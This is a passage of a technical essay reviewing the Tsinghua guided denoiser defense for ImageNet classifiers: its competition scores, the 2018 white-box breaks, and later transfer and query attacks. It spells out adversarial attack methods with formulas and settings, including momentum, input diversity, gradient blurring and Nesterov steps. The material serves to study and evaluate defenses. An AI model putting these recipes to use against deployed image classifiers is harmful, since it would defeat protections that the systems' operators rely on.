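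The team's competition score of 95.3% is much higher than the accuracies in its paper, where the defended Inception v3 labelled only about 76% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly. Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of photographs. The organizers took their labels from a pretrained classifier and checked them, so if they discarded the photographs it got wrong, none of the remaining ones was hard for a standard network. The competition score therefore can't be compared directly with the roughly 70% that the denoiser reached in the paper's black-box tests.

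Many of the attacks were also weak. The organizers had supplied the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues as a sample program, and it ranked 44th of the 91 untargeted attacks. It fooled the defenses on 35% of images on average, compared with 78% for the winning attack. In the targeted track, the best sample program, an iterated attack with 20 steps, ranked 24th of 65. Across both tracks, more than half of the attacks used to score the defenses were no stronger than the organizers' sample programs.

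The targeted attacks made the defenses' task easier still, because they transfer poorly between networks. They made up more than a third of the entries and counted as much as the untargeted ones, but even the best succeeded on only 40% of images, and each failed completely against at least one defense. A defense still lost a point for any wrong label, even if it wasn't the attack's target.

### One attack among 145

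The organizers reported that the winning denoiser gave 691,044 correct labels, for a normalized score of 0.953164. Dividing the first number by the second gives 725,000 trials, or 145 attacks on 5,000 images each. Teams had entered 156 attacks, so at least 11 must have dropped out because they failed to process every image.

The winner made 725,000 − 691,044 = 33,956 errors, an average of 234 per attack. Its worst-case score was 0.1184, so it mislabelled 4,408 of the 5,000 images under one attack. That attack caused 13% of all its errors.

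Those 4,408 errors lowered the winner's average score by 0.6 percentage points (4,408/725,000). Each attack supplied one of 145 equal parts of the score, so no attack could have lowered it by more than 0.69 points. A defense that failed on every image under one attack but made no errors under the others would have scored 99.3%. If the attack that caused those 4,408 errors had crashed on one image, the organizers would have excluded it and the winner would have scored 95.9%.

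The Tsinghua entry finished 21,489 correct labels ahead of the runner-up. It would still have come first if it had mislabelled every image from any four other attacks, since that would have lost it at most 20,000 correct labels.

The average limits how many attacks can have worked this well. The 144 attacks other than the worst one caused 29,548 errors in total. Twelve attacks that each fooled the winner on at least half the images would have caused at least 30,000, so at most 11 of the 144 did. At least 133 of the 145 attacks therefore fooled it on fewer than half the images, despite its low worst-case score.

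The choice of attack matters, though. One picked at random from the 145 would have fooled the winner on about 5% of images, while the most effective one would have fooled it on 88%. The contest's attackers could not query the defenses, so they had no way to choose. An attacker who could submit even a few images and see the labels would soon find out which attack worked.

The 88% is more striking given the budgets. If the random draw was even, a quarter of the images, 1,250, had a budget of only 4/255. The winner labelled 592 images correctly in total, so the attack must have fooled it on more than half of the 1,250, even if all 592 were among them. With only 50 batches, the draw could have been uneven, so this is likely but not certain.

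Rafael Moraes's entry, ranked 24th, had the highest worst-case score of all 107 defenses. It made 92,989 errors, nearly three times as many as the winner, but they were spread much more evenly across attacks. No attack fooled it on more than 2,321 images, which is 3.6 times its average of 641. The worst attack on the winner caused almost 19 times the winner's average number of errors. Ranked by worst case, the winner would come fifth of the seven defenses in the table.

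The organizers did not describe how Moraes's defense worked. Its median time of 17 seconds per batch matches the baseline's, so it was probably a single network of similar size with little or no input preprocessing. The 53.6% is only an upper bound on its robustness, because nobody had designed an attack specifically for it. An attack that computed gradients through the defense might have lowered the figure considerably.

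The organizers ranked teams only by average score and calculated the worst-case scores after the contest, so it would be unfair to fault the winning team for its worst case. A team that gave up average accuracy to defend against the single worst attack would have dropped in the ranking. The organizers took the high averages as a sign that practical systems might reach a reasonable level of robustness against black-box attacks, and the low worst-case scores as a sign that an adversary who found the right examples could still fool those systems.

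### Which attack was it?

The organizers' report does not name the attack that reduced the winner to 11.8%, and Liao and colleagues' account of the competition gives only the average score. One hint comes from Akiba's *NIPS’17 Adversarial Learning Competition*, which reports that a participant re-scored the attacks with a method similar to PageRank, Google's formula for ranking web pages. Such a method presumably gives more credit for fooling a defense that resists most other attacks. The attack from Akiba's team at Preferred Networks, which had placed fourth, came first in this ranking, and Akiba concluded that it was especially effective against the top defenses.

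For that attack, the Preferred Networks team used 128 graphics processors to train one large network that turned a photograph into an adversarial example in a single pass. The attack took 76 seconds per batch, less than a fifth of the time taken by the three attacks ranked above it. Most other leading teams computed gradients for each image and adjusted it step by step. For example, toshi-k's *Kaggle NIPS Competitions 2017* describes a fifth-place entry that modified the standard iterated attack and ran it on three models.

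The network learned to flatten fine texture, such as a panda's fur, and to add shapes like jigsaw pieces. Many classifiers then labelled the pictures "jigsaw puzzle", an ImageNet category, though the team had not trained the network to produce that label. The winning entry's denoisers had trained mostly on iterated gradient attacks, so their training data may not have included shapes like these.

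Smoothed perturbations are another candidate. The entrant erko, who placed fourth among the defenses, reported that some teams had developed them during the contest. Against defenses that blur the image, they succeeded on as many as 50 to 60% of images, and a denoiser trained on sharper noise could have missed them too. The organizers ran every attack against every defense, so their full results would identify the attack, but their report gives only each entry's totals and its worst score.

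## What happened when the attack was run through the denoiser?

Neither the competition nor Liao and colleagues' own tests included attacks computed through the denoiser. Two groups tried such attacks in February and April 2018, and both reduced accuracy to 0%. Both results came out before the denoiser paper appeared at CVPR in June.

### The two breaks

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) were the first to run the attack through the denoiser, in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. Their tests included the two highest-ranked defenses from the competition. They began by repeating the oblivious attack, computed on the undefended classifier, at a budget of 2/255, half the smallest budget in Liao and colleagues' tests. The defended classifier got 75% of ImageNet photographs right, about as many as without any attack. They then ran projected gradient descent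 on the denoiser and classifier as a single network, at the same budget, and accuracy dropped to 0%.

This was an ordinary attack that started from a random point inside the budget for each of 1,000 randomly chosen images and took at most 100 steps. Each step was meant to lower the margin, which is the classifier's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. A negative margin means a wrong answer, but the attack stopped early only if the margin fell below −5, so that the mistakes would be confident. Many of the attacks in the paper finished in fewer than ten steps. Uesato and colleagues applied the same limit of 100 steps to all their attacks, so the difference between 75% and 0% probably comes from which function they attacked rather than from extra computation.

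Two months later, Athalye and Carlini attacked the code and weights that TSAIL, the Tsinghua team, had published, so a faulty replication can't explain their results. They ran unmodified projected gradient descent through the denoiser and classifier together, at 4/255, and also reduced accuracy to 0%. Their targeted attacks, which tried to make the protected classifier output a randomly chosen label, succeeded every time.

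Liao and colleagues had tested the guided denoiser at 4/255 as well as 16/255, so Athalye and Carlini are not quite right to describe 4/255 as a stricter limit than the original papers considered. Their attack broke the denoiser at a limit where it had a published score. robust-ml, a website that lists open-source white-box defenses and outside analyses of them, gives the denoiser's claimed accuracy at 4/255 as 75%.

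The same note also broke Pixel Deflection, another CVPR defense. Neither paper reports an attack on the full competition entry, but an attacker could compute its gradient by combining the gradients of its four branches, which would take about four times the computation. Fooling four networks at once may require a slightly larger change to the image, but there is little reason to think the entry would have withstood this attack.

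### Why the gradient was there to use

Suppose D is the denoiser, f the classifier and J the loss. The attacker wants to know how the loss of the whole system changes with the incoming image x. The chain rule gives the answer as a product:

∇ₓ J(f(D(x)), y) = M(x)ᵀ · g

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the cleaned image D(x), computed by backpropagating through the classifier. M(x) is the matrix of the denoiser's derivatives, where each entry is the rate at which one output value changes with one input value.

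The oblivious attacker instead uses ∇ₓ J(f(x), y), which differs from the true gradient in two ways. It evaluates the classifier at the image before denoising, and it omits M, the only part that depends on how the denoiser responds to a change in the image. Taking more attack steps doesn't correct either error.

The guided denoiser subtracts its noise estimate n(x) from the image, so D(x) = x − n(x), and M is the identity matrix minus the derivatives of n. The identity matrix passes the classifier's gradient back to the image unchanged. The derivative term adjusts that gradient, directing the attack away from changes that the denoiser would cancel and towards those it would let through or enlarge.

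Nothing in the denoiser prevents this calculation. The U-net consists of convolutions, batch normalization (which rescales a layer's values), ReLUs and simple interpolation, all of which training software can differentiate. The Tsinghua team's training program already sent a gradient back through the classifier into the denoiser, so an attacker only has to continue the same backward pass to the image.

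The guided denoiser differs from defenses with obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defense can obfuscate its gradients: it can use operations that have no useful derivative, make random choices when it runs, or compute through so many steps that the gradient vanishes or explodes. The denoiser is differentiable, uses no random numbers and processes each image once. Athalye and colleagues wrote that when a preprocessor is smooth and differentiable, computing gradients through the preprocessor and classifier together is often enough to defeat the defense. Their techniques for recovering a lost gradient were unnecessary here because the gradient was available, although the original test had not used it.

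However, the denoiser's published results do show one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list for spoiled gradients, which is that black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks. Against the class label guided denoiser, Liao and colleagues' black-box attacks lowered accuracy by one to two points more than their "white-box" attacks did. An attacker who knows more should never do worse, so something was wrong with the "white-box" attacks. They were weaker because they used the gradient of a different system, not because the gradient was hidden.

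Omitting adaptive attacks was normal at the time. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no designers of new defenses tested them against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020.

### A worked example

A constructed example shows how a cleaner can pass the oblivious test perfectly and still make the classifier easier to fool. Suppose an image has two values, x₁ = 0.3 and x₂ = 0.1. The classifier adds the two values it receives, z₁ + z₂, and is correct when the sum is positive. The image's score is 0.4.

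Now put a cleaner in front that turns (x₁, x₂) into (2(x₁ − x₂), 0). It turns this image into (0.4, 0), and the score is still 0.4, so the cleaner costs nothing when there is no attack. (The example ignores the rule that pixel values can't be negative.)

An attacker targeting the undefended classifier lowers both values by ε. The score falls to 0.4 − 2ε, so the classifier is wrong once ε exceeds 0.2. An oblivious attacker submits the same altered image to the system with the cleaner. The cleaner subtracts one value from the other, so the equal shifts cancel and the score stays at 0.4 for any ε.

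The score of the whole system is 2x₁ − 2x₂. Its gradient is (2, −2), so an adaptive attacker does best by lowering x₁ and raising x₂.

| Attack | Change to (x₁, x₂) | Score without cleaner | Score with cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | (−ε, −ε) | 0.4 − 2ε | 0.4 |
| Adaptive | (−ε, +ε) | 0.4 | 0.4 − 4ε |

The cleaned system fails once ε exceeds 0.1, half the change needed to fool the undefended classifier. At ε = 0.15, the adaptive attacker submits (0.15, 0.25), the cleaner turns it into (−0.2, 0), and the classifier misclassifies the result. Without the cleaner, no attack of that size could have pushed the score below 0.1. Anyone who tested the cleaned system only with the oblivious attack would report perfect robustness at every budget.

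The attack budget limits only the change to the denoiser's input, so the output can change by more. In the example, each input value moves by 0.15, and the denoiser's first output moves by 0.6. An attacker who knows how a denoiser responds can therefore use it to amplify the perturbation.

A purifier can also make a classifier harder to attack. If the image were (0.3, −0.1) instead, the undefended classifier would fail above ε = 0.1 and the defended one only above ε = 0.2, so the same purifier would double the change an attacker needs. The oblivious attack fails against the defended classifier in both cases, so its results don't show whether a purifier helps or harms.

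The real denoiser is not linear and did not cancel the oblivious attack as completely. But it was trained on perturbations computed without a denoiser, and it learned to cancel those.

### The autoencoder result from 2014

Gu and Rigazio had run the corresponding experiment more than three years earlier. They trained an autoencoder to clean adversarial digits, joined it to the classifier, and attacked the two as one network. They tuned the attack until it fooled each network more than 99% of the time, then compared the average distortion, which is based on the squared change to each pixel. Lower distortion means the network is easier to fool.

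| Classifier | Error on old attack, with autoencoder | Distortion to fool classifier alone | Distortion to fool both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 2.3% | 0.084 | 0.049 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 2.2% | 0.087 | 0.051 |
| Classifier built on an autoencoder | 2.7% | 0.098 | 0.043 |
| Convolutional network | 2.6% | 0.095 | 0.038 |

The denoiser removed most of the errors caused by the old attack, which had fooled the networks on nearly every digit. But a new attack, run through the denoiser, needed 41% to 60% less distortion than the old one. The reduction was largest for the convolutional network, whose error on the old attack had fallen from 100% to 2.6% with the denoiser.

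Gu and Rigazio pointed out that an attacker can send the error signal back through any preprocessing and find new adversarial examples. Liao and colleagues cited the paper but did not repeat the joint attack on their own denoiser.

Gu and Rigazio thought the autoencoder might have added weak spots because it was trained without information about the classification task. The guided denoiser did have this information, because its training loss came from the classifier's responses, but accuracy still fell to 0% at a very small perturbation budget. Task information was evidently not enough when the training attacks didn't account for the denoiser.

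Uesato and colleagues wrote that their result echoed Gu and Rigazio's, who had found the combined network more vulnerable than the classifier alone. But both the defended network and an undefended ImageNet classifier scored 0% at 2/255 in Uesato's tests, so the scores don't show whether the guided denoiser made Inception v3 easier to fool. Testing that would require measuring the smallest change that fools Inception v3 with and without the denoiser, as Gu and Rigazio did for digits.

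Later work suggests that the purifier itself can be attacked. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) found that adversarial images contained more unwanted noise after passing through a preprocessing network than before. The paper proposes keeping the classifier fixed and training the preprocessor on adversarial examples computed against the full system. This adds the inner maximization that the guided denoiser's training lacked, but it takes more computation because the attacks must change as the preprocessor learns.

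### Measured risk and true risk

Uesato and colleagues used the denoiser to illustrate a more general point about what a robustness score measures. They defined the true adversarial risk of a model m as its average loss when every image undergoes the worst permitted change:

L = average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of ℓ(m(x + δ), y) ]

In practice, researchers choose an attack a and report the loss on the images it produces:

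L̂(a) = average of ℓ(m(a(x)), y)

The paper calls the difference between them the model's obscurity to that attack:

Obscurity(a) = L − L̂(a)

If the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, both risks are error rates. In the replication, the denoiser's measured risk was 25% under the oblivious attack, but the attack through the whole system showed that its true risk was 100%. Its obscurity to the oblivious attack was therefore 75 percentage points. Almost all of the 25% was error the classifier makes without any attack, so the oblivious attack revealed almost none of the denoiser's vulnerability.

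Obscurity is usually only a lower bound, because a stronger attack might reveal a higher true risk. Here it is exact for the images tested, because risk can't exceed 100%. Uesato and colleagues also tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and its 47% accuracy was only an upper limit on its robustness. For only 0.2% of images, a search that didn't use gradients succeeded where projected gradient descent had failed, which suggests that 47% was close to the true figure but doesn't prove it.

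The measured risk under an attack is also biased towards making the defense look good, and testing more photographs doesn't remove the bias. Liao and colleagues could have run their oblivious attack on a million images and still reported about 75%. Accuracy on a random sample of clean photographs, by contrast, may come out a little too high or too low, and a larger sample brings it closer to the real figure. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a few hundred or a few thousand samples are often enough to estimate average behaviour, but sampling can't do the same for the worst case.

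Obscurity describes a defense paired with a particular attack, not the defense alone. The guided denoiser's obscurity was 75 points against the oblivious attack and zero against projected gradient descent run through the whole system. Uesato and colleagues call a model transparent if its obscurity against some efficient attack is low, so the guided denoiser is transparent even though it is not robust. An adversarially trained network may be both transparent and robust, and a defense that does hide its gradient may be neither.

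Uesato and colleagues suggest asking, before running any experiment, whether the evaluation would detect adversarial examples if the model had them, and specifically whether the attack would converge on the true worst case if it ran for long enough. It was clear in advance that the oblivious attack on the denoiser would not, because it maximizes the loss of the classifier alone. Running it for longer only makes it better at fooling the classifier without the denoiser. For defenses like this one that are differentiable from end to end, Tramèr and colleagues later advised attacking the whole system, including any preprocessing wherever possible. They also advised starting with plain gradient descent and adding complexity only when that fails. Plain gradient descent was enough against the guided denoiser.

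## Did the denoiser protect against attackers who could not see it?

Both of the 2018 breaks relied on access to the denoiser's weights. Liao and colleagues had argued that attackers with this access are less likely in real systems, so defending against black-box attacks "has more practical meaning". If they were right, the guided denoiser could still be worth using even if it failed completely against an attacker who can see it.

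### The dispute over the right attacker

Some of the disagreement came from a definition. Liao and colleagues used "target model" to mean the classifier without its denoiser, so they counted an attack computed on the bare classifier as white-box. They admitted in a footnote that such attacks were really oblivious. The footnote was already in the first version of the paper, from December 2017, so they did not add it in response to the breaks. But it is easy to miss because they attached it to the name of a test set, and they still claimed in the abstract that their method improved robustness to both white-box and black-box attacks.

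Athalye and Carlini thought the oblivious test worth very little because many published defenses already passed it, so passing it hardly distinguished a new one. They also doubted the black-box claim because a black-box attacker may still know about the defense and because, in their experience, defenses that fail white-box tests tend to fail black-box tests too.

That last point amounts to a prediction about the guided denoiser that Athalye and Carlini did not test. They ran only white-box attacks, and the experience they cited came from Carlini and Wagner's earlier work on detecting adversarial examples, not cleaning them. Uesato and colleagues also broke the denoiser, but both they and the competition's organizers credited it with real progress against black-box attacks.

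Liao and colleagues had a reasonable case, because a company that runs a classifier on its own servers can keep the weights secret. A defense that stops most attacks made without the weights would then be useful even if it stopped no others. Their supplement also has evidence that the denoiser added protection beyond that of the network behind it. Putting a denoiser in front of the adversarially trained Inception v3 raised its accuracy on black-box images at 16/255 from 62.0% to 72.1%. But they offered no evidence of how often real attackers lack the weights, and anyone who uses their published weights cannot rely on secrecy.

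A black-box score also depends on which transfer attacks exist when someone measures it. In 2018 and 2019, three groups published stronger attacks and tested them on the competition entry.

### Why iterated attacks transfer badly

The attacks that work best on a known network are often poor at fooling an unknown one. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, computed attacks on Inception v3 with a perturbation limit of 15/255 and tried them on Inception v4. The one-step attack fooled Inception v3 on 64.6% of images and Inception v4 on 23.5%. The iterated attack fooled Inception v3 on 99.9%, but Inception v4 on only 14.8%.

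Xie and colleagues explained this as overfitting. The extra steps make the image exploit details of one network that other networks don't share, much as a model can memorise its training data and then do badly on new data. *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2019) compared the pixels of the adversarial image to a model's parameters, the network under attack to its training data, and the unseen network to its test data. If that is right, the usual remedies for overfitting should also make attacks transfer better. Most of the new attacks used one of the two main remedies, more varied data or a better optimizer.

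Momentum, from the Tsinghua team's winning attack, belongs to the second kind. The attack keeps a running total of past gradients and steps in the direction of the total:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓ J(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓ J(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁) )

Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values gives every step equal weight, and μ (usually 1) sets how much of the earlier gradients to keep. A direction that appears in only one step is outweighed by the other steps, so the attack is less likely to follow a peculiarity of the network near one particular image.

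Xie and colleagues randomly varied the image before computing each gradient, so that the perturbation had to work on many slightly different versions of it. With a set probability (0.5 in most of their tests), they resized the image from 299 pixels wide to a random width of up to 329 and padded it with zeros at random positions to reach 330, and otherwise they used it unchanged. The random changes raised the iterated attack's success on Inception v4 from 14.8% to 35.5%, and adding momentum raised it to 63.9%. Success on Inception v3, the model whose gradients they used, stayed at 99.9%.

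### Input diversity against the competition entry

Xie and colleagues then rebuilt the top three competition defenses and attacked them under the contest's rules. They computed each attack against eight public networks at once. The table gives the share of images on which each attack fooled each defense.

| Attack | Denoiser entry (1st) | iyswim (2nd) | Anil Thomas (3rd) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated | 14.0% | 35.6% | 30.9% |
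| Iterated, with momentum | 14.9% | 45.7% | 46.6% |
| Iterated, with input diversity | 22.7% | 58.4% | 48.0% |
| Iterated, with both | 20.0% | 69.8% | 64.4% |

Xie and colleagues reported an average success rate of 73.0% for the combined attack across six targets, but they had computed the attack on three of those networks. The average for the other three, which are defenses, is 51.4%. Against the denoiser, the combined attack had a success rate about five points higher than momentum alone, and the denoiser entry still labelled about four images in five correctly. This is the denoiser's best result among later attacks computed on several networks at once.

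The test favoured the denoiser, however. The attack used random resizing and padding, which the runner-up's defense also uses, and some of the researchers behind the attack had built that defense. They noted that the denoiser works quite differently.

The denoisers' other advantage was that the attack used almost the same networks as their training data, so they faced perturbations much like those they had trained on. Liao and colleagues trained the competition denoisers on two kinds of harmless image (clean photographs and photographs with random noise) and twelve kinds of adversarial image, the hardest of which came from iterated attacks on a group of eight networks. Xie and colleagues also attacked a group of eight, and seven of them were the same. The eighth was a ResNet with 152 layers instead of 101. The attack had an advantage too, because its eight networks included two of the four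 classifiers inside the entry, but that evidently did not help it much.

Xie and colleagues also quote the official contest result for the Tsinghua team's own momentum attack, which fooled the team's denoisers on 13.6% of images. The unnamed contest attack that fooled them on 88% must therefore be a different one.

### Blurring the gradient

The next attack came from the denoiser's own designers. Three of them, with one colleague, wrote *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, in which Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) set out to beat the defenses that still seemed to resist transfer. They wanted a perturbation that would keep working if the picture moved a few pixels, so they maximised a weighted loss over shifted copies:

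maximise Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ · J(Tᵢⱼ(x), y)

Here Tᵢⱼ shifts the image by i pixels one way and j the other, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of that shift, smaller for larger shifts. With shifts of up to seven pixels in each direction, there are 225 copies, and computing a gradient for each would make every step 225 times as expensive. Dong and colleagues replaced all this with one gradient and a blur. They compute the gradient for the unshifted image, average it with shifted copies of itself, and take the sign of the result:

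xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign( W ∗ ∇ₓ J(xₜ, y) )

W is a 15 by 15 grid of weights, and ∗ means sliding W over the gradient and taking a weighted average at each point.

The derivation has a gap. If a small shift left the network's loss unchanged, the gradient would move with the picture. Shifting it back would then give the original gradient, and averaging 225 identical copies would blur nothing. The blur appears only if the gradient stays in place when the picture moves. Dong and colleagues checked that the loss varies smoothly over shifts of up to 10 pixels, which supports the idea of invariance but not this assumption. The case for the method therefore rests on its results. The method tends to change neighbouring pixels in the same direction, so the perturbation is smoother than ordinary adversarial noise.

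Dong and colleagues attacked eight defenses at 16/255 with 1,000 images from the competition. They computed the attacks on four publicly available networks, none of them adversarially trained (Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and a 152-layer ResNet). The table shows how often each attack, computed on all four together, fooled the denoiser entry. For comparison, it gives the figures for the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 without a denoiser and the average over all eight defenses.

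| Attack | Denoiser entry | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 4.9% | 13.4% | 21.4% |
| One-step, blurred | 29.9% | 31.6% | 36.0% |
| Momentum | 38.6% | 32.8% | 45.6% |
| Momentum, blurred | 73.3% | 69.6% | 72.8% |
| Momentum and input diversity | 57.7% | 45.9% | 61.9% |
| Momentum and input diversity, blurred | 82.6% | 78.0% | 82.0% |

The denoiser entry was by far the best of the eight defenses against the one-step attack. The strongest attack fooled it more than four times in five, an average result among the eight, even though the attacker had not seen it. Attacks computed on the ordinary Inception-ResNet v2 alone, with all the improvements, fooled it on 58.7% of images.

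In all four tests with an iterated attack, the entry also did worse than the plain adversarially trained network, which is one of its own four classifiers. In the contest that network had been 18 points behind the denoisers, partly because contestants could compute attacks on it directly, a disadvantage it didn't have in these tests. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the denoisers, because two of the entry's classifiers had only standard training and one of those, ResNet-152, is closely related to a network the attackers used. Still, by 2019 there was no sign that the four denoisers and four classifiers together resisted strong transfer attacks better than a single adversarially trained network.

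Dong and colleagues stressed that their attacks took no account of the defenses. That is true of how they computed each image, but less true of how they designed the method. They tested three kinds of blur and eleven sizes against defenses that included the denoiser and kept what worked, which a real attacker with no access to those defenses couldn't do. This probably made little difference, since the success rate levelled off once the blur grid reached 15 by 15, and a second group soon got a similar result with a smaller grid.

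### Nesterov steps and faint copies

The second group, Lin and colleagues (mostly at Huazhong University of Science and Technology), made two changes to the attack, each applying one of the two remedies for overfitting.

To improve the optimizer, they borrowed a refinement of momentum that Yurii Nesterov introduced in 1983. Momentum will carry the image some way in the old direction whatever the next gradient is, so the attack computes that gradient at the point where momentum is about to carry the image, xₜ + α · μ · gₜ, instead of at the current image. If the old direction is about to overshoot, the gradient there can correct it a step earlier.

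To vary the data, Lin and colleagues divided every input value in the picture by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and averaged the gradients over the five copies. They had found that four ImageNet networks gave nearly the same loss when all values were multiplied by anything from 0.1 to 1.3, though they acknowledged that they did not know why. Each fainter copy therefore works like an extra network to attack, and the attacker doesn't have to train one. The faintest copy, at one sixteenth, lies outside that range, and they don't explain why it is safe to include.

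These two changes alone made attacks transfer much better between ordinary networks. Attacks computed on Inception v3 with standard projected gradient descent fooled Inception v4 on 17.3% of images, and the two changes raised that to 76.0%.

They combined both changes with the blur and the random resizing, computed the attack on four ordinary networks at 16/255, and tested it on six defenses. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that almost all of the tested networks classified correctly.

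| Attack | Denoiser entry | Average of six defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 36.9% | 38.9% |
| Momentum and input diversity, blurred | 84.8% | 75.6% |
| All of these, with Nesterov steps and faint copies | 96.1% | 90.3% |

The first two rows are close to Dong and colleagues' 38.6% and 82.6%, even though the photographs, one source network and the blur size differ. This independent replication strongly supports the earlier result. In the last two rows, the denoiser entry did worse than every other defense in the test. The runner-up's random resizing and padding failed on 91.3% of images, and randomized smoothing, which averages predictions over many noisy copies of the input, failed on 71.4%.

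### Why the denoiser lost ground

Dong and colleagues proposed their own explanation for why defenses resist ordinary transfer attacks. They drew attention maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most affect a network's answer. The maps of three ordinary networks looked alike, but those of four defended networks, including the denoiser, looked different. An attack fitted closely to the regions that one ordinary network relies on would therefore fail against a network that relies on other regions, and blurring would make the attack less closely fitted. This may well be part of the answer, but it applies equally to all the defenses, so it doesn't explain why the denoiser was weakened more than the others.

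Its training set offers a more specific reason. The competition training set contained 14 kinds of image, one of which was a one-step attack on Inception v3 at 16/255. When Dong and colleagues ran this attack on new photographs, it fooled the entry on only 2.1% of them. When they blurred the gradient and changed nothing else, it fooled the entry on 18.4%. They repeated the comparison with the three other source networks and with all four together. Each time, the blur raised the attack's success rate more against the denoiser entry than against any of the other seven defenses. With all four networks together, the rate rose 25 points against the denoiser entry, and the next largest rise was about 18.

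This is consistent with the denoiser having learned to cancel the particular fine-grained patterns in its training set. None of the 14 kinds of adversarial example in that set were made with blurred gradients, input diversity or even the team's own momentum attack. An adversarially trained network has a similar problem because it also learns from a fixed set of attacks, but it has no separate component trained only to recognise one style of noise.

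The black-box tests in Liao and colleagues' supplement had already shown the logits guided denoiser's lead over the adversarially trained Inception v3 shrinking as the attack grew stronger. The denoiser led by 16.7 points against the one-step attack at 16/255, by 3.8 points against the four-step version, and by 0.1 points against the eight-step attack on five networks. The published average of the first two results hid this decline.

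It is fair to object that nobody retrained the denoiser, although Liao and colleagues had proposed adding new kinds of attack to its training set. A denoiser trained on blurred and diversified attacks would probably do much better against them. But the defender would still lag behind, because an attacker can quickly change the style of noise, and the defender then has to notice the change and retrain.

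The 2019 results also looked less surprising given the contest's worst case, in which one unidentified 2017 entry had already fooled the denoisers on 88% of images, at budgets mostly smaller than 16/255. Dong and Lin and their colleagues published methods for this kind of success that add only a few lines of code to a standard attack. Their figures are lower bounds for a transfer attacker today, who can use the same methods and newer ones.

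Three of the researchers who developed the denoiser changed their view considerably. In 2017 they had presented black-box protection as the more practical goal. Two years later, they wrote that the denoiser and seven other defenses "are far from real security" and unfit for use in real applications.

### Attackers with queries, and smaller budgets

None of these attackers knew that a denoiser was there. Athalye and Carlini had in mind a better-informed attacker, who could train their own denoiser by the published recipe, compute the attack through it, and hope that the attack transfers to the real one. None of the three transfer papers includes such a test. The attack would probably work well, since Liao and colleagues found that a denoiser trained with one classifier protects another almost as well as its own denoiser does. This suggests that denoisers trained this way learn similar corrections.

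An attacker who can send images to the classifier and read its answers doesn't need transfer attacks. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019), from the Tsinghua group, compared many attacks and defenses under one set of rules. Its eight ImageNet models included the contest's runner-up but not the group's own winner. The closest evidence is its results for JPEG compression, which, like the denoiser, is a fixed cleaning step that gives the same output for the same image. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a classifier behind JPEG compression kept between 59% and 63% accuracy against four transfer attacks. Against three attacks that used the classifier's output probabilities, with up to 20,000 queries per image, it kept 2.1%, 2.1% and 0.0%. A defense that added random noise inside the network kept 79.7% and 78.7% against the two that estimate the gradient from those probabilities,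 because its answers change from one query to the next and spoil the estimate. The denoiser uses no random numbers, so it would not have this protection.

Dong and colleagues set query attacks aside in their translation paper, saying they needed too many queries to be practical. Such attacks are hard to carry out against an online service that limits each user to a few hundred images a day, but they are practical against a classifier on a device the attacker owns.

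The denoiser may still protect against black-box attacks that are weaker or make smaller changes. Both 2019 papers tested it only at 16/255, the largest budget in the contest. At the contest's mixture of budgets, it labelled about 80% of images correctly under Xie and colleagues' combined attack, although that attack resembled the denoiser's training data. At 4/255, the best evidence is Liao and colleagues' own eight-step attack on five networks, under which the denoiser was 16 points more accurate than the undefended classifier but less than two points more accurate than the adversarially trained one.

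## Why did other input-cleaning defenses fail?

An ordinary gradient attack broke the guided denoiser because the denoiser is a differentiable network. Other researchers designing purifiers at the same time had considered this danger, and the gradients of their defenses were much harder to use.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven had obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of them completely and one partly. The table gives each defense's accuracy under attack. The perturbation limits and image sets differ between rows, so the table doesn't rank the defenses.

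| Defense | What it does | Gradient | Images | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations | Rebuilds the picture before classification | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags unusual inputs (its designers did not call it a defense) | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
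| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random units in the network | Random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the picture's size and position at random | Random | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the picture towards more probable pixel values | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the picture with the nearest one a generator can draw | Vanishing | MNIST | 55% |
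| Adversarial training | Trains on attacked images | Usable | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains partly on images that fool an earlier network | Usable | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

### Shattered gradients

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because some step of the defense has no useful derivative. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tried to cause this on purpose in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*. They tested five ways of cleaning ImageNet photographs. The three simple ones were cropping and enlarging, storing each colour value in 3 bits, and JPEG compression. The other two rebuild the picture. Total variance minimization keeps a random half of the pixel values and constructs the smoothest image that agrees with them. Image quilting assembles the picture from a library of a million 5-by-5-pixel patches of clean photographs, so no pixel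 that the attacker touched remains.

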